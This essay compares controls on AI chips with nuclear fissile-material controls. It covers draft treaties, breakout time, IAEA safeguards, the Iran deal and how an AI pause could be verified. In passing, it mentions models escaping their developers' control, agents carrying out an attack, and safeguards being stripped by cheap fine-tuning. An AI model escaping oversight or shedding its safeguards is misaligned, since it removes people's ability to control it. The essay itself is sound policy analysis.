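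Several later proposals do address the input. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, in which monitors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a controlled data centre and governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement. Any factory that monitors could not track would have to stop production. In the worst case, all production of new AI chips would stop, though the paper describes this as unlikely because so few companies can make them.

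Tracking lets governments know where the chips are, but it does not limit how many there are. If every chip went to an approved building while production continued to grow, the overhang would be harder to use secretly but just as large when the agreement ended.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, comes closer to the equivalent of shutting down reactors. It provides for monitoring of chip production and allows a cap on yearly output, so that nobody has enough spare capacity for a rapid breakout. It also limits training directly. Monitoring of training runs starts at 10²² operations, which sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a week. This threshold is meant to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

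Zvi thought in 2023 that training was the best place to impose a limit, because it takes a great deal of specialised equipment and expertise, while almost anyone can build on a finished model. This is a good reason to limit training, but it depends on the equipment staying scarce. If chips became plentiful during a long pause, more groups could train a forbidden model, and the limit would become harder to enforce.

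AI also has an existing stock, in the form of finished models. The draft treaty accepts that governments cannot stop people from using models already released for download. It would instead prohibit training those models further with more than 10²³ operations. This resembles the compromise on fissile material, since people could keep what they had but not turn it into something more dangerous.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because governments cannot dilute or bury a method that researchers already know. The draft treaty would ban some research, but its drafters expect some progress anyway. Inspectors would therefore watch medium-sized training runs to see how much developers could achieve with a given amount of computing, and adjust the limits accordingly. Unlike plutonium in storage, a fixed stock of chips becomes more capable as algorithms improve, so the limits would need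 adjusting even under a complete freeze on chips.

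## Computing power compared with fissile material

Proposals to treat AI chips like enriched uranium are based on the assumption that controlling the input is enough to control the product. This approach has largely worked for nuclear weapons. Like uranium and plutonium, chips are necessary, expensive and hard to make, but they differ from those materials in ways that affect how long a pause could last and whom it could bind.

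### Necessary, expensive and countable

Every frontier model so far has been trained on a large number of advanced chips, just as every nuclear weapon has been built with fissile material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accept this similarity but reject most of the others.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares the compute behind an AI with the quantity of fissile material in a bomb, which influences the size of the explosion. It cites a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because the models with the most compute are mostly newer and also have better algorithms and data. The quantity of fissile material is also only a loose guide to a bomb's explosive force, because design matters a great deal.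 The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb produced about 21,000 tons from some 6 kilograms of plutonium.

By 2025 the leading AI supercomputers each had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Supporters of controls on compute often point out that sites this large are hard to hide.

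Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI data centre's computing power. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling units on each building, then estimated how much heat the building could remove and therefore how much power its computers could use. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's sales, they concluded that the campus was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

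The Horinger data centre has cost about $6.4 billion so far. Its first AI building began operating twenty months after workers started clearing the land, going by the dates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A large data centre is therefore quite similar to a plant for making fissile material in cost and construction time.

Counting chips is less exact than weighing plutonium. Cottier and Bye's estimate has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Chips also vary in performance, whereas pure uranium-235 is the same everywhere. The main chip at Horinger has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about two and a half times as much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the American government secretly has a credible estimate of China's total. Governments planning a pause could probably find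 every site as large as Colossus 2 but would struggle to account for a few thousand missing chips.

### Few suppliers, for now

Haydn Belfield thinks that the supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares the number of manufacturers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, lists equipment that has both nuclear and other uses, and each item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

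Advanced chips are like fissile material in that their production can be controlled, and they are easier to control. Many countries mine uranium, and the basic centrifuge designs are decades old. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nobody could sell an advanced chip factory in the same way, because it depends on machines that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes.

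Belfield proposes that the supplier countries export their best chips only to countries that meet shared safety standards for AI. Five governments would be enough to start such an agreement, which is a great advantage over a treaty that every country must join. But the agreement would have more power over a buyer such as Saudi Arabia than over the United States, which is both a supplier and home to the leading laboratories. Export limits also give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip supply, as China is doing.

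Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia, and that its best chip has about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia's total output of computing power is therefore about 25 times Huawei's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

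Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Other countries cannot yet buy Huawei's AI chips instead of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling AI chips abroad.

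During a six-month pause, China's chip industry would hardly matter. It would matter more during a long halt to chip production that bound Nvidia but not Huawei. With a four-year lag, Huawei would reach Nvidia's 2026 output in about 2030. The United States could also give up its advantage sooner by exporting chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

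A developer with weak chips can often make up for their quality by connecting more of them, whereas nobody can make a bomb from any amount of the weakly enriched uranium in power-station fuel. Using more chips takes more money, electricity and engineering time, and Chinese chips also come with unreliable, poorly documented software. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, but to train on domestic ones when they have to.

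The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved toward using Huawei chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported earlier that using them had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still answered most requests on Western hardware. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering requests is easier than training, so this does not show that DeepSeek could train a frontier model on Huawei chips alone. DeepSeek's experience suggests that withholding the best chips delays a determined developer and raises its costs, whereas a country without fissile material cannot build a bomb.

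### Chips go out of date

Chips can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium when it explodes. Belfield argues that chips are still hard to stockpile because newer ones make them obsolete within months or years. A developer has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier, so suppliers can restrain it by refusing to sell.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that had a tenth of the world's capacity and received no more chips would see its share fall to 3 percent after a year and about 0.3 percent after three. By contrast, a country could stop producing plutonium for three years and still have all the bombs it started with.

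But old chips lose their value only because other people get better ones. If governments stopped chip production everywhere, today's chips would remain the best available, and a hidden stock would stay useful until it wore out. Belfield's argument is therefore strong when a single country breaks the rules while everyone else keeps buying new chips, but much weaker under a worldwide freeze, which would do most to prevent an overhang.

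### The same ability from less compute

The physics of a chain reaction does not change. The American government has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, compared with about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki weapon. Skilled designers may need less, but the official figures imply a reduction of only about a third since 1945. Even the lower estimates of algorithmic progress imply that AI developers reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by more than a third every year.

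Belfield gives a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4. By the draft treaty's reckoning, sixteen H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a run of that size would take about 2,240 H100s a hundred days. If algorithms keep improving at a constant rate, the number needed to match GPT-4 falls quickly:

| Years after GPT-4 | H100s needed for 100 days if algorithms improve 3 times a year | H100s needed if they improve 10 times a year |
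|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,240 | 2,240 |
| 2 | 249 | 22 |
| 4 | 28 | Less than one |
| 6 | 3 | Less than one |

The right-hand column is probably too extreme, since some of the methods behind such gains save much less compute in small runs. But even by the middle column's figures, a university department could build a model that only a handful of companies could build in 2023.

A limit on compute would have to fall just as quickly to keep blocking the same ability. At a threefold yearly improvement, training a model to match GPT-4 would take fewer than 10²² operations, the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, after about seven years. At a tenfold yearly improvement, it would fall below the threshold after a little over three years. GPT-4 turned out to be safe enough to sell, but the same calculation applies to any later model that is not safe enough.

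*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that as algorithms and chips improve, an ability that only rich developers have at first spreads to people with less and less compute. Rules on compute may therefore affect when people get an ability, and who gets it first, more than whether they get it. Governments would have to use the delay to prepare defences.

The large developers also benefit from better algorithms, so without a pause they would have much stronger models to defend against the weaker ones that everyone else could build. A pause removes part of that protection by stopping the large developers while smaller groups catch up. This argument is stronger against a very long pause than against a short one, and it would do little to persuade anyone who thinks the large developers' own models are the main danger.

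Belfield replies that training the most advanced models will still require enormous sites. He expects that by 2030 a training run might use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's did and about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations supply. He concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

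### Copying a model

Each additional bomb requires more fissile material, but a developer can copy an AI model with only enough storage to hold it. A model made of a trillion numbers, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Stolen bomb designs have done less damage than one might expect, because building a bomb also requires fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites historical research showing that design information was often not enough to build a weapon. It finds no nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model, which lets a moderately skilled person use the model without the computing power needed to train it.

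Klyman and Piliero add that intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but can do little once a model is available for download. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on harmful material. Restricting access to chips still provides some control after a model's release, because a large model needs several advanced chips to run, and running a million copies takes a data centre. Such restrictions would restrain a government that wanted huge numbers of AI workers much more than a terrorist who wanted advice on making a poison.

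Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The best of these models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American ones by some months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Open-weight models nine months behind would not catch up during a six-month pause. In a longer pause, they would eventually reach the level at which the leaders had stopped, and anyone could then download a model that capable.

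A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining the file, by training its own model on the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The technique is common and legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

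Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation has helped them. Reuters gave two accounts in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), each of which favors the side it came from. An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress in narrowing the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

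A company can distil a rival's AI model by training its own model on the rival's outputs, but a country cannot make plutonium from electricity it buys from a neighbour's reactor. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have let companies keep selling their models, so rivals could have kept distilling them. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict who may use the models as well as who may train them.

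### No critical mass

Fissile material has a physical threshold, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. No comparable amount of compute is known to separate safe models from dangerous ones. The European Union's AI law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither threshold comes from a theory of when models become dangerous.

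A LessWrong writer who argued in 2026 that a global pause was unlikely called such thresholds arbitrary and easy to game, and added that a model might be dangerous at one task but fairly harmless at others. An arbitrary limit can still be useful if it leaves a wide safety margin. The line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, at 20 percent uranium-235, is partly a convention, but it works because a bomb made from material close to the line would be impractically large. With AI, nobody knows how wide the margin is, or whether better algorithms have already eliminated it.

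Governments might also fail to notice when a rival had developed a dangerous AI system. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, no such evidence would reveal the first superhuman AI, and people might recognise it only gradually. Even with the radioactive samples, some senior American officials refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over. Parties to an AI pause could easily make the opposite mistake and suspect a breakthrough that had not happened, which would tempt them to resume development.

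### Telling civilian from military use

Klyman and Piliero consider the most important difference to be nuclear technology's sharp line between civilian and military use. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has made agreements with nearly 50 countries that depend on this distinction. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes business emails can also write propaganda. A rule against harmful AI would therefore also restrict much useful AI.

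They are right about AI but draw too sharp a line between peaceful and military nuclear technology. The centrifuges that make power-station fuel can also make bomb material, and enriching uranium to 4 percent takes about three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90 percent. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations. American intelligence analysts warned in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium bomb programme looked almost exactly like a peaceful one. If governments could control nuclear technology despite this, the lack of a clear line cannot by itself make AI uncontrollable.

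In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a theory that explains why nuclear agreements worked anyway. They argue that the prospects for arms control depend on two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, a government needs closer inspections to detect cheating. The second is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. If it is everywhere, inspectors checking one thing will learn secrets about many others, so governments keep them out.

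| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from about 1970 | Agreements with little or no inspection, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with close inspection, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone", as with cyber weapons |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses overall. An inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the host country's tanks, ships or factories, so governments can accept inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

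Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed type over time, giving 29 cases. Long-range rockets were one technology that changed. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow rejected the inspections that Washington wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The two governments could tell them apart by satellite, and they signed limits without inspections.

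By the 1980s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology led to a ban, the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated.

Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to be hard to verify, because military AI will look much like civilian AI from outside, and checking the difference would mean examining systems that governments and companies use for almost everything. Their theory is persuasive about a ban on military AI, but it applies less directly to the pause the letter requested, which would have stopped all training above a certain level, regardless of who did it or why. Inspectors would need to distinguish a large training run from the ordinary work of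 answering customers on the same chips, rather than military use from civilian use.

Vaynman and Volpe's study did not test controls on an input like computing power. It excluded components such as microprocessors, although they expected most of the excluded technologies also to be widely used and to have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. The rocket case also suggests that governments can make a technology easier to control. For example, they could require companies to train large models only at designated sites, separate from the data centres that serve customers. This would be expensive, because companies now save money by using the same chips for training and for serving customers.

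Belfield's figures give more reason for hope on the second property. The best AI chips are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips and only about 1 in 400,000 of chips of every kind, so a limit on them would leave phones, cars and nearly all ordinary computers unaffected. As hardware, they are a niche product like centrifuges, but one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army on the same day. Under the theory, governments would resist inspections mainly because of what the inspectors might see running on the chips.

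Klyman and Piliero would focus on rules for behaviour, which Vaynman and Volpe also consider more promising in the dead zone. In 2015, for example, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that their countries would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the tools. Within a few years, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Rules for using AI could reduce propaganda or accidents at sea, but they would do little about the danger that most worries supporters of a pause, that a model will escape its developers' control before anyone has decided how to use it.

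### Before the first disaster

Governments limited nuclear weapons after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The LessWrong writer considers this the main reason to doubt a global AI pause, which would have to come before superhuman AI exists. Anyone can understand that one bomb destroys a city, whereas the case against superhuman AI takes a long time to explain and is easy to dismiss as science fiction. The writer also notes that no company was selling nuclear weapons for profit and, like Zaidi and Dafoe, sees no obvious plateau for AI.

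The chronology is right, but a demonstration did not bring quick agreement. The Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima, and the superpowers did not sign a treaty limiting their tests until 1963. A demonstration has not always been necessary, either. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and in 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had used them widely. Governments gave up little by accepting those bans, because few of them strongly wanted the weapons. A halt to frontier AI would require them to give up more than almost any other restriction they have accepted, and it is hard to find one that required a comparable sacrifice before any disaster had occurred.

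Smaller AI incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited in September, might serve as warnings. They can persuade people who follow the subject closely, but it is doubtful that they could move voters and generals as a destroyed city did. An AI disaster of that size might come too late to be a useful warning.

### Learning from a poor match

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that critics who list such differences miss much of the value of the comparison. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of both technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and safety rules within countries. Many list the same differences as Klyman and Piliero but still find the history useful.

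Hatz identifies three uses of the nuclear comparison that do not require a close match. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely, including what is new about it. Past failures serve as warnings. Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, for example, and the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a secret lead. Old proposals such as the Baruch Plan also make bold new ones easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too.

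This is a good defence of studying the history. But Hatz searched for works that draw recommendations from the nuclear record, so the review can show how researchers use the comparison but not how often it misleads them. The argument is also weaker for controls on chips. Ord's warning about spies would hold even if chips had nothing in common with plutonium, but a government that expects a chip limit to work like a plutonium limit assumes that the two inputs behave alike.

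| Property | Does the likeness hold? | Consequence for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and expensive | Yes | Only a few developers have to stop |
| Countable | Mostly | Large sites are hard to hide, small stocks are not |
| Few suppliers | Yes, more so than for nuclear equipment | A few governments can restrict supply while China lags |
| Keeps its value in storage | Only if production stops everywhere | A cut-off hurts one violator more than it supports a worldwide freeze |
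| Amount needed stays the same | No | Limits on compute have to keep falling |
| Product is hard to copy | No | Released or distilled models escape controls on chips |
| Physical danger threshold | No | Any limit is a guess about the margin of safety |
| Civilian uses | Both have them, AI far more | A pause costs more, and inspectors see more secrets |
| Danger already demonstrated | No | Governments would have to act on a forecast |

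## Checking that a pause is kept

The 2023 letter called for a "verifiable" pause but didn't explain how to verify it. Verification has to expose a breach early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator benefits, but it doesn't have to make cheating impossible.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. An agreement can withstand a breach only if

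detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose a country that broke an AI pause would need 12 months to train a dangerous model. If its rivals needed 3 months to notice and 6 months to respond, for example by imposing sanctions or disabling data centres, they could stop it with 3 months to spare. But if better algorithms halved the training time to 6 months, the agreement would fail. Better inspections would not help, because even with instant detection the response would take the full 6 months.

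Better algorithms could erode the margin quickly. If the cheat has a fixed number of chips, breakout time is proportional to the compute it needs. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, breakout time drops from 12 months to 9 in just over three months, and the agreement stops working. If limits on research slowed the improvement to 10 percent a year, the margin would last about three years.

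### Nuclear safeguards

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors then check the declarations, much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each site they calculate

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If nobody has removed any nuclear material, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero. The IAEA (2014) describes this accounting, and checking it on site, as the core of its safeguards.

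Measured amounts of nuclear material never exactly match a plant's records, because every measurement has some error. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, ten times what the International Atomic Energy Agency counts as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show whether somebody moved material between visits.

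The IAEA visits most often where a bomb would take the least time to make. It aims to detect a diversion within one month if the material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium ready for use, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment. According to guidance reproduced by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, detection time should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts. The agency could therefore meet its goal and still detect a diversion only when the parts were ready, leaving governments no time to respond.

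Accounting also can't detect material that a government never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and missed its secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to search for undeclared work. It also uses intelligence from governments. In 1993, partly because of American satellite pictures, it demanded a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. The agency had good grounds for suspicion, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop the programme permanently.

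### Keeping Iran a year away

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. According to Reuters (2026), the aim was to extend the time Iran would need to produce a bomb from two or three months to a year. Iran says it has never had a nuclear weapons programme.

The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) lists the limits Iran accepted. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235 and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It had previously held about 10,000 kilograms, according to Senator Manchin's office.

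A rough calculation shows why the deal needed limits on both machines and material. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making enough material for one weapon, at the agency's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium but only about 1,500 from uranium already at 3.67 percent. One of Iran's old centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year. Ignoring the time needed to rearrange the machines, these figures give the following breakout times:

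| Stock of 3.67 percent uranium | 10,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kg | 2 months | 4 months |
| 300 kg | 6 months | 12 months |

Halving the number of centrifuges would have gained two months by itself. With the stock also limited to 300 kilograms, it gained six, because that amount is too little for a bomb and Iran would have had to enrich mostly natural uranium.

These breakout times cover only the production of material, not the work of building the weapon (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2024). JINSA (2022), a Washington institute critical of the deal, thought that a breakout time of under two months might be too short for the United States and its partners to detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond. By that standard, a one-year breakout time left a margin of about ten months.

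A secret plant would have avoided the limits on declared sites, so the deal also covered the supply chain. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, Iran had to let inspectors monitor its uranium ore and its production of certain centrifuge parts. To run a secret plant, it would have needed secret sources of both.

President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began breaching the limits in 2019, and United Nations sanctions returned in 2025, according to Malay Mail (2026). Breakout time fell to three or four months by December 2020 and to a week or less by November 2024. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that delays to inspections would also make a breakout harder to detect quickly.

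American officials warned that Iran's programme had advanced too far to restore the original 12-month breakout time, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Iran could give up uranium and dismantle machines, but its engineers would still know how to build better centrifuges. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and were at war with Iran again in 2026.

The deal failed openly, not because inspectors overlooked a secret bomb. One party left, another then exceeded the limits, and the remaining governments could not bring either back. An AI pause would face the same risk if a new American president could abandon it.

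### A breakout limit for AI

In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, a writer on LessWrong proposed designing an AI pause on the same principle as the Iran deal. Governments would set the limit far enough below the first dangerous model that a skilled and well-funded team starting from permitted models would need at least two to three years to build one. The writer counted a model as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons.

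The writer's main reason was that each model helps to build the next, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A harmless model could therefore still leave too little time to stop someone who breaks the pause. The writer thought uranium was different because every kilogram takes the same work to enrich. That is true for a given level of enrichment, but raising the level takes less work as it gets higher. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent is useless in a bomb, yet almost three-quarters of the work needed to make it usable in one is already done. A limit on permitted models is much like a limit on enrichment, so the Iranian precedent fits better than the writer claimed.

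Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI. According to JINSA, Iran's depended on the amount of enriched uranium, its level of enrichment, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. Inspectors could measure all of these, but nobody knows how much compute or research a dangerous AI will take. The writer therefore chose a wide margin, preferring to estimate three years and have it turn out to be one, rather than estimate one year and have it turn out to be four months. In the example above, detection and response take nine months, so one year would be enough but four months would not.

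To get that margin, the writer would destroy some existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The writer estimated that self-improving AI is one to two years away and that the best freely downloadable models are six to eight months behind the leaders. Since a cheat could start from a downloaded model, destroying the leaders' models would add eight months at most. These figures suggest a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which mostly falls short of the target. Limits on chips would have to make up the difference, and the writer suggested that a pause could allow more chips if it permitted only weaker models.

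Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a developer had destroyed a model. Unlike plutonium, which they can weigh, a model is a file, and they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. A hidden copy would be less useful if inspectors could account for the chips needed to develop it further.

### A treaty built around chips

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The treaty is therefore far stricter than the pause proposed in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models.

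The drafters, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a low limit on compute partly because better algorithms would make models trained at that scale more capable by the time a treaty took effect.

Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

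Inspectors would then have to confirm what the chips were doing. They could measure a site's power use and network traffic, or rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, chips need much faster connections for training than for answering users, so slow network cables could prevent large training runs while allowing ordinary use. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace many visits, but the drafters expected secure ones to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would remain on site or make sure chips they could not monitor stayed switched off.

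The appendices to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could break the limit and how hard those clusters would be to find. The column for 10²⁷ operations gives the same calculation for a hypothetical dangerous model that needs a thousand times the permitted compute.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | How hard to find | Expected registration |
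|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Uncertain | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Possibly quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Difficult | Within 2 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the treaty in less than two weeks, but it would still be far from training the hypothetical dangerous model. This gap is the treaty's safety margin. But if algorithms improved threefold a year for four years, the same cluster could then train that model in about five months.

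The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while the drafters expected the smallest clusters to take up to two years. That delay matters little while small clusters are harmless, but it would be serious if a breakthrough made them dangerous.

### Secret data centres

The most obvious objection is that a government could declare most of its chips and hide the rest. The drafters took this seriously and thought smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The lower figure would be enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in four months.

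They reply that a large project leaves many kinds of evidence. Satellite images can show the power lines and cooling equipment of the largest sites. Inspectors could also compare sales records with declared stocks, visit factories that use suspicious amounts of power, and interview the people who build data centres. Smuggled chips scattered among many buyers are hard to find but of limited use for one large training run.

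This reply is convincing for the largest sites but weaker for the others. The drafters proposed up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need unanimous approval from an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled this power, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century.

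The other side could still learn something from a refusal, and both countries would continue to spy on each other. The draft would also permit governments to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort. That threat might work against a small country, but it would risk a major war if made against the United States or China, so each of them would have to rely mainly on threatening to resume its own development.

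### Research that leaves little trace

Inspectors can see data centres from space, but work on a better algorithm is harder to detect because it may begin with a few people and an ordinary computer. The drafters cited an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. If a similar breakthrough happened in secret, inspectors would not know that their limits were out of date.

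The treaty would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Approved training runs could use only methods on an agreed list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The drafters estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential to frontier work. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum.

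People expose secret programmes, but sometimes very late. The Soviet Union employed thousands of people in its illegal biological weapons programme, and Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Offers of asylum might produce an earlier warning, but a pause with a breakout time of a year or two could not depend on them.

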